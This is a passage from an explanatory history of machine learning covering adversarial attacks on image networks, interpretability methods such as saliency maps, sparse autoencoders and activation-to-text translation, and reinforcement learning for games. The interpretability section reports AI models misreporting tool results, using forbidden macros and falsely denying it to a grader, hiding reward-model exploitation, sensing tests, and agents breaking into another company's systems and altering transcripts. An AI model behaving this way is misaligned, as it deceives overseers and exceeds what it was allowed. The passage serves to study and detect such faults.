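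Researchers had expected a network that recognised new photographs well to tolerate tiny changes, since such changes don't alter what a photograph shows. The networks did tolerate random noise, even when it changed the pixels far more than the attack did. Testing on held-out images had not revealed the weakness, because images drawn at random from the same source as the training data almost never include an adversarial example.

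An image altered to fool one network also often fooled another with a different design or different training photographs, so the fault was not specific to one set of weights. An attacker could therefore build a substitute network, alter an image to fool it, and use the same image against a system whose weights were secret. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied this kind of transfer between large networks on a large dataset. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that changes a network's label for most photographs and also works on other networks.

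Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complained that many papers dated the whole subject from this discovery, ignoring a decade of work on spam and malware. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2013, is an example of that earlier work. They used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files from several kinds of detector, including ones that were not deep networks.

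### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow search that Szegedy's team had used with a single step. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to find how the loss changes with each pixel value.

Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with input xᵢ. If the attacker changes each input by a small amount ηᵢ, then

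loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. Every term in the sum involves a different input, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time, by adding ε where gᵢ is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

Such small changes matter because their effects can add up across many inputs. Suppose a linear score has 150,528 inputs, as many as AlexNet, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose also that each input changes by ε = 0.007, which was about one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale in Goodfellow and colleagues' test. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only √150,528 × 0.01 ×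 0.007 ≈ 0.03.

In the formula that turns scores into probabilities, raising one category's score by 10.5 multiplies its odds by more than 36,000, while raising it by 0.03 multiplies them by 1.03. Random noise would have to be 388 times stronger to have the same typical effect as the attack, which would exceed the whole range from black to white.

With a change of this size, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99 percent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used a much larger ε there, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits.

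| Model | Error on altered digits (percent) | Average confidence when wrong (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Deep network | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Deep network trained with random noise | 86.2 | 97.3 |
| Deep network trained on altered digits | 17.9 | 81.4 |
| Classifier that responds only near stored points | 55.4 | 1.2 |

The linear classifier did worst, so depth was not the cause. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks barely helped, and the error was still 91.1 percent when the attack targeted all twelve. The last classifier in the table made many errors but with almost no confidence, which is what an engineer would want from a system given an unfamiliar input. However, such classifiers generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep versions that both resisted the attack and fitted the training data.

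### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The large improvement in the fourth row came from adversarial training. At each step, Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool the current network, then trained it on both the altered digits and the originals. Adding random noise to the digits was a poor substitute because it rarely changes an image in a direction that increases the network's error.

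A network trained against one quick attack may still fail against a more patient one. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues set a stricter goal, which was to choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max loss(x + δ), over all changes δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

No one can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network, so the researchers approximated it with a repeated attack called projected gradient descent. At each step, the attack changes the image slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign, then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to ε. With ten steps per image, training needs about ten extra forward and backward passes for every ordinary one. Adversarial training of this kind became the dominant defence.

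Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and would still label correctly after any permitted change. Most research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories, and allows each of an image's 3,072 colour values to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each value can then take up to 17 levels, so one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰.

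Nobody can try every possible alteration to an image, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better one might succeed. The measured share of robust images is therefore an upper bound on the true share. Testing more photographs gives a more precise estimate of how often these attacks fail, but no information about attacks that nobody has thought of. Only a proof can guarantee that an image is robust, and researchers began to attempt such proofs for small networks in 2017.

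### The broken defences of 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how misleading the upper bound could be. They re-examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of them, by Madry's group, held at about 47 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

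A defence can hide the gradient, for example by rounding every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then has no direction to follow and fails, although images that fool the network still exist. To find them, the attacker runs the network with the rounding in place but calculates the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough. Other defences altered each image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs.

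The designers of the broken defences had tested them, but mostly with attacks that the defences happened to block. Afterward, researchers expected anyone proposing a defence to attack it with methods designed for it, and to assume that the attacker knew exactly how it worked. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. One of the four doesn't use gradients, and a network counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their scores against AutoAttack and has entry rules that exclude defences that merely obstruct gradients.

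The standard set of attacks made results comparable, as ImageNet had done for ordinary accuracy. Custom attacks were still needed, since a defence can have weaknesses that the standard set misses.

### How robust networks are now

An ordinary network that correctly classifies 94.8 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images can get every image wrong when the images are altered to fool it. The best results against such attacks come from adversarial training on very large amounts of data. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), added 50 million synthetic pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. In one comparison, a network trained only on the real photographs withstood a repeated gradient attack on 57 percent of images. With nine synthetic pictures for every real one, that rose to 74 percent.

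The table gives their best results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The ImageNet row shows the strongest of four networks examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

| Images | Largest change allowed per value | Accuracy on unaltered images (percent) | Robust accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
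| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 82.5 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Accuracy under attack improved from 47 to 75 percent in seven years, but the CIFAR-10 network that reached 75 percent still mislabels at least one image in four under attack, compared with about one in 24 ordinary images. These figures apply only to the kind of change in the definition. A network that withstands changes of 8 steps per value may fail if an attacker rotates the image or changes a few pixels by a large amount.

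Reznik and colleagues looked for a different kind of failure by using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. For instance, one network labelled a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86 percent of the time. The networks' average had to be 50 percent, because a person choosing between two networks' labels always agrees with exactly one of them. A fairer test took 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Training against tiny changes has therefore not made these networks draw the line between categories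 where people do.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why these altered images fool networks, but they have not reached a consensus. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the errors to linearity. Weighted sums make a deep network easy to train, but they also let many small changes add up, as in the example with 150,528 inputs. This explains why linear classifiers fail too. It may also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, if networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. In their tests, when a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, the two models gave it the same wrong label 85 percent of the time.

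If a network were exactly linear near a photograph, however, a single step would be the best possible attack and repeated small steps would gain nothing. In practice, repeated attacks are much stronger. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests linearity more directly. A network whose units compute max(0, …) is made of many linear pieces, and one can calculate exactly where a straight line between two images crosses from one piece to the next. Lines toward adversarial examples crossed many pieces, typically more than lines in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the theory but not the weaker one, because small contributions can still add up along a path that bends.

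Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples come from features that are predictive but fragile. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint textures that people don't notice, which an attacker can alter without visibly changing the picture. In their main experiment, they slightly altered each photograph until a network mislabelled it, for example a dog as a cat, and kept the wrong label. They then trained a new network only on these images, nearly all of which looked mislabelled to a person. The new network correctly labelled 63 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It could not have learned to do this if the alterations had been meaningless noise.

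On this view the fault is a kind of shortcut, except that the pattern also holds in the test photographs. The alterations may not be entirely meaningless to people, though. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the alterations many networks produce for the same photograph cancels the noise and reveals features that people can recognise.

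Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked inside the network instead. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features must overlap. If a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, activating each of those by 0.1 raises the cat feature by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Few of those features are active at once in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can activate them all.

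Gorton and Lewis tested this on tiny networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Superposition can't fully explain why these attacks work. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a classifier that told threes from sevens using one weighted sum and no hidden layer, so it had nowhere to store overlapping features. Its error still rose from 1.6 to 99 percent.

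The newest explanation concerns the set of all images that a network confidently labels as, for example, a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was at least 90 percent sure that it was looking at a cat. They then measured in how many independent directions the samples varied. If λ₁ to λ₃₀₇₂ are the variances in each direction, the measure is

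(λ₁ + … + λ₃₀₇₂)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₃₀₇₂²)

which equals k when the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it came to about 3,060 of the possible 3,072, against about 10 for real photographs of one category. A second method, which underestimates large values, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Most of the network's "cats" looked like static. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a short step from a photograph of a truck is likely to reach it.

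The figure of 3,060 partly restates the problem that small changes can fool a network. The samples began as noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and if a slight change is enough for the network to classify them as a cat, they will still vary in nearly all those directions after the search. A comparison of 18 networks gives better evidence. The more robust ones had smaller regions, down to about 250 dimensions, although nobody had trained them for that. In a few categories of the most robust networks, the search turned noise into a recognisable horse or deer.

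These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Many weak but predictive patterns would give a network many directions in which small changes add up, and overlapping features would add more such directions. Salvatore and colleagues describe the resulting shape, which a fix would have to change, but they do not establish how training produces it.

### Whether the attacks matter in practice

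In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, objected that research on invisible changes had drifted away from real security. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than calculating a pattern of pixels. Few real attackers need their changes to be invisible. For example, Biggio and Roli describe how spammers put their text in pictures once filters could analyse the text of messages, then covered the pictures in visible speckles once filters could analyse those too.

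The objection is right about most threats to image systems, and is a good reason not to treat robust accuracy as a measure of security. It applies less where people profit from evading a classifier and can easily try again, as with spam and malware. The weakness also extends beyond images, and researchers later used a similar search to beat Go programs stronger than any human player.

Invisible changes are also worth studying for a reason unrelated to attackers, because they test a requirement that is easy to state. Nobody can write a specification for recognising a cat, but a network should at least give the same label to two pictures that look identical to people. Rushby asked for this kind of minimum competency in 1988, and an ordinary network that labels 95 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly can fail this requirement on every one of them.

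## Trying to explain what a network computes, 2013 to 2026

An adversarial example shows that a network has a fault, but not what the network was computing when it failed. Interpretability researchers try to work that out by examining the network's internals.

People call networks opaque, or "black boxes", for different reasons. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses "black box" both for models that a company keeps secret and for models too complicated for anyone to follow. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a model of the first kind, which was proprietary to an outside company. Publishing a model's weights would end the secrecy, but nobody could understand AlexNet by reading its weights, as an engineer can with a spam filter.

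Language models are networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They brought another problem, because they can give fluent reasons for their answers that may not match the computation behind them. By contrast, MYCIN's explanations matched what it had done because they listed the rules it had just applied. Interpretability researchers work on unreadable weights and unreliable explanations, while secrecy is mostly a matter for contracts and law.

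### Saliency maps and generated images

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus wrote that without understanding how convolutional networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. They covered one part of a photograph at a time and recorded how the network's output changed. If hiding a dog's face sharply lowers the probability of "dog" and hiding the grass does not, the network depends on the face.

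Karen Simonyan and colleagues got a similar picture from a single backward pass, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Backpropagation gives the rate at which the score S for "dog" changes with each pixel value xᵢ, and the size of that rate is the pixel's saliency:

saliencyᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Plotting these rates as an image gives a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would affect the score most. The rates in a deep network differ from one photograph to the next and hold only for very small changes, whereas in a spam filter the rate for each feature is its weight.

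That last condition can make a map misleading. Suppose a score depends on one pixel through S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, and raising it further does nothing. At x = 2 the score's rate of change is zero, so the map shows the pixel as irrelevant, although setting it to zero would reduce the score from 1 to 0. A later method, integrated gradients, averages the rate along a path from a blank image. The average between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x attributes the full score of 1 to the pixel.

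Simonyan and colleagues also used the gradient to generate a picture of a whole category. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the image to maximise the category's score minus a penalty for extreme pixel values. Doing the same for a single unit inside the network is called feature visualisation. The search often produces an image that looks like static, as it did for the confident "cats" that Salvatore and colleagues sampled. Researchers therefore add a preference for smooth, natural-looking pictures, but some of what appears in the pictures then comes from that preference instead of the network.

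### Maps of broken networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map that neatly outlines the bird in a photograph is evidence that the network relies on the bird. They replaced the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before, and so on down to the first, redrawing the maps at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

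When the researchers destroyed parts of the network, plain gradient maps changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions of the picture. The maps from two other popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network they destroyed. In a second check, the researchers trained a network on digits with random labels, so it could learn nothing about what a zero looks like. Some methods still produced tidy outlines of the zero. Only two of the methods tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

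Some of these outlines come from the photograph itself. One method multiplies each pixel's rate by the pixel's value, so the picture remains visible in the result whatever the rates are. In an example in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the bird remains visible even when the network is fully random.

This matters to anyone who offers a saliency map as safety evidence. Suppose an engineer uses Guided BackProp to confirm that a car's camera system responds to pedestrians and not to the pavement behind them. A network with random weights would have produced the same map, so the map is not evidence for either conclusion. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, because a map that depends on the weights can still misrepresent what they do.

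### The dispute over high-stakes decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that wherever a mistake could ruin someone's life, people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain ones they can't. An explanation that matched a network in every case would have to be as complicated as the network. A simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong, and its users can't tell when.

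One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. A defence lawyer can read the rules and object that the first one uses a client's sex, much as an oncologist could object to one of ONCOCIN's rules.

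Others replied that accuracy matters more than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials showed that it was effective. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton asked whether a cancer patient should be forbidden an AI surgeon that can't explain itself but cures 90 percent of patients, if a human surgeon cures 80 percent. Human experts are opaque too. MYCIN's evaluators sometimes contradicted themselves, even though they could presumably have given reasons for each judgment.

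In his question, Hinton assumes that the 90 percent will hold for the next patient. A measured accuracy holds only for cases like those in the test, and examining how a model works can reveal that its accuracy depends on a shortcut, as researchers have found with medical images. The comparison with human experts is also weaker than it looks, because copies of a network all make the same mistakes, while doctors tend to make different ones. Still, there is better evidence for a model tested in a large, well-run trial on the right patients than for an untested model that people can understand.

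The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the data. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of named measurements, such as ages, blood counts and prior offences, where simple formulas and short lists of rules are often as accurate as any other method. The Oregon formula that beat expert judges at predicting grades is one example. On raw images, sound and text, models with learned features were far more accurate, as the 2012 ImageNet result showed for images.

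Researchers have tried to build readable image networks as well. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one in which each patch of a picture contributes separately to the final score. Its maps of these contributions did change when the researchers randomised the weights. But only the last step is readable. An engineer can see that a patch counted toward "bird" but not what the earlier layers detected in it.

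### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

The obvious way to read those earlier layers is to see what activates each unit. In the image network InceptionV1, researchers found a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such mixed responses was superposition, the overlapping storage that Gorton and Lewis blamed for adversarial examples.

A small example shows how overlapping storage can work. Suppose a layer has two units, which can take negative values, and has to represent cats, cars and boats. It can give each a direction, 120 degrees apart:

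cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures how much "cat" is present by multiplying the two values by cat's numbers and adding the results. A cat alone gives 1, and a car alone gives −0.5, which max(0, …) turns into zero. Two units can therefore hold three features as long as only one is present at a time. If a cat and a car appear together, the units hold (0.5, 0.87) and the cat reading falls to 0.5. Neither unit represents a single feature. The second, for example, is positive for cars and negative for boats.

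A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It describes a layer's activity h, the list of its units' outputs, as a sum of many directions d, each in an amount f that can't be negative:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The number of directions, m, is much larger than the number of units. Training minimises this sum's squared error plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ. The penalty is needed because the same activity can be described in many ways. In the example, cat, car and boat add up to (0, 0), so an output of (1, 0) could mean either one cat or two cats plus a car and a boat. The amounts total 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

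The autoencoder's directions come without labels. People can label each one by looking at the pictures or passages that activate it most, but an autoencoder for a language model can have millions of directions, too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system that uses other language models to write the labels, and ways to score the labels' quality.

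Autoencoders also miss a good deal. Researchers can measure how much by replacing the real activity with the approximate sum and running the rest of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at just one layer usually made a language model perform no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

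The need for autoencoders is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of that evidence, attributes the hard-to-interpret units in InceptionV1 to flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements to the design and the same training data, at least 99 percent of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 percent of units in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. A 2023 OpenAI project had estimated that 1.7 percent of units in an earlier model were interpretable.

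Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90 percent depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to ignore. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a critic who writes as testingthewaters replied that people wanted such research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A label that fits a unit's behaviour on ordinary text may not fit in unusual situations, which matter most for safety.

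### Tracing a computation

Knowing which features are active does not explain how they produce an answer. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for this, called circuit tracing, on its Transformer Circuits Thread. It follows one response at a time:

- Researchers train a substitute for part of each layer, which produces nearly the same output from labelled features like an autoencoder's.
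- They run a prompt and hold fixed the model's choice of which earlier words each word draws on. A feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features, so each one's contribution is its amount times a weight.
- They draw the contributions as a graph and delete the weak links.
- They suppress a feature in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

One graph showed how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimated the sum while others computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used. The researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

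*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a more worrying case. Anthropic's testers had asked a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. Behavioural testing had found this misreport, and the graph added a plausible cause by showing that the model had already computed a number ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result.

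### Translating activity into text

The main subject of that paper is a more direct approach, which trains one copy of a language model to describe another's activity in English. Earlier systems of this kind, such as *LatentQA*, learned from activity paired with questions and answers, so somebody had to know the right answers beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got round this by adding another copy of the model, which turns the description back into numbers. If h is the original activity and ĥ the reconstruction, both copies train to reduce

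‖h − ĥ‖²

A description counts as good if the second copy can recover the activity from it. By the end of training, the text preserved 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activity. This criterion doesn't require the text to be readable English or true, so the two copies might have developed a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

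The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

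The method's most important finding concerned Anthropic's own safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, which makes good results less reassuring. Developers had mostly checked for this recognition by searching the model's written output for remarks about being tested. In 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each response into written descriptions. They counted the responses in which at least one description referred to a test.

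By this measure, more than 5 percent of responses showed awareness of being tested in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in writing. Written mentions appeared in more than 5 percent of responses in only one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. In that evaluation, the translations showed less awareness than the model's written remarks did, because they covered only 50 points in a response several thousand words long.

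The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. If the program that graded the descriptions wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5 percent of responses. When the researchers tested the grader on 50 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged two, both about designing evaluations, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 14 percent. The researchers got better evidence by rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven.

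Translating a model's activity into written descriptions helped explain other faults too. Anthropic's team told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The descriptions of its activity presented the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model never mentioned this in its writing. In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

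The descriptions often get details wrong. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentions. The researchers trust themes more than details, and repeated claims more than isolated ones, but they could check these rules only on claims about the text the model had read. The other claims are about what the model was computing, and nobody has an independent record of that to compare them with.

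### An auditing contest and a negative result

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the tools on a model with a known fault. Other researchers had trained it to exploit 47 supposed biases of the programs that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then tried to find the root cause. Without the translations or the model's training data, the agent succeeded in fewer than 3 percent of attempts. With the translations, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent, according to Anthropic figures that Machine Herald (2026) quotes.

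Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the contest. They found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the biases. An agent with access to the model's early training documents did well by searching them for the words "reward model", and translation did not improve its results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already had similarly disappointing results. In early 2025 it reported that a simple classifier trained on a model's raw activations recognised harmful requests better than one that used an autoencoder's features. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where it could measure progress.

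### How companies use these tools in 2026

The most widely used tool, the probe, is among the simplest. It is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that detects one thing from a network's internal activity. It needs far less computation than translation, which writes about 500 words or pieces of words for each point it describes and becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand points. Anthropic uses probes to catch requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind uses them against cyberattacks, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Some attempts to get past Google DeepMind's safeguards still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time. Both systems are designed to detect misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by the model, but Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect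 when a model is cheating on a task.

Investigators do not always have access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and the investigators found successful small alterations in about 7 percent of those they evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and their 91-page report never mentions interpretability.

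Anthropic now gives this kind of investigation a higher priority. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, and now favoured work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it computes. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

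Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers still know little about how well they work or where they fail.

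## Game playing from 2013: systems trained on a score

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, and chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always finds the strongest reply. In the 1990s chess experts and engineers wrote the evaluation function by hand. By 2017 programs were learning better evaluation functions by playing against themselves.

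### Deep Blue's evaluation function

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Its 480 special-purpose chips searched about 126 million positions a second. Deep Blue's evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features, most of which the team had created and tuned by hand (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001).

One group of features covered rooks, which move in straight lines and are stronger on a column with no pawns in the way. For each column, the chip checked whether an enemy pawn stood on it (two possibilities), how well the enemy blocked or guarded it (four), whether one of the player's own pawns stood on it (two), how many rooks were not stuck behind their own pawns (zero, one or two), and how close it was to the centre (four). That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 cases, each with its own value in a table. If the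 column was next to the enemy king, the chip also used between half and twice that value when assessing the king's safety.

A grandmaster could read such a table and object to an entry, much as oncologists did with ONCOCIN's rules. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team added features to correct specific faults seen in those games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The number of features rose from about 6,400 to more than 8,000.

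Judging thousands of values together was much harder. When Campbell and colleagues used a program to fit the weights for the pawns that shelter a king, they found their hand-tuned weights had been systematically too low. They also couldn't add a feature after the chips were made, because the evaluation function was part of the hardware.

Learned evaluation already had one famous success from the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, also from IBM, taught itself backgammon with a small neural network and came close to the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go went less well. Chess programs have since adopted learned evaluation too. Stockfish, a leading chess program in 2026, evaluates positions with a neural network, although people still choose some of its inputs, such as which pieces are under threat.

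### Learning from points

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind combined this with a deep network to play Atari video games. The network's input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action it produced a number, Q, that predicted the total future reward after taking that action, with later rewards counting slightly less:

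r₁ + 0.99r₂ + 0.99²r₃ + …

Nobody could label a screen with the correct Q, so the program used its own next prediction:

target = r + 0.99 × (highest Q on the next screen)

Suppose the network predicts 5 for moving left. The program moves left and gains 1 point, and the highest prediction on the next screen is 4.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, so gradient descent raises the prediction of 5 slightly. Early predictions are worthless, but each target includes the points actually gained, and over many updates those points also affect the predictions for the earlier actions that led to them. The program also made some moves at random, since otherwise it might never discover better ones.

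The same design learned seven games, beating earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three. By 2015 DeepMind had tested it on 49 games, and it reached at least 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29. It scored almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long sequence of actions before earning any points.

The score was the specification, the training signal and the test result, so if it left out something the designers wanted, a higher score would not reveal the omission. To use the same settings for every game, Mnih and colleagues also changed the score during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. The program therefore learned to value a 10-point target as much as a 1,000-point one.

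### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and nobody had written a good evaluation function for it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest likely moves. The network trained first on 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time, and then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. A second network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on whole games, it memorised their results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training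 games and 0.37 on held-out ones. Training it instead on one position from each of 30 million self-play games brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

AlphaGo then searched ahead. From each position, the search followed the move with the highest value of

Q + 5P√N / (1 + n)

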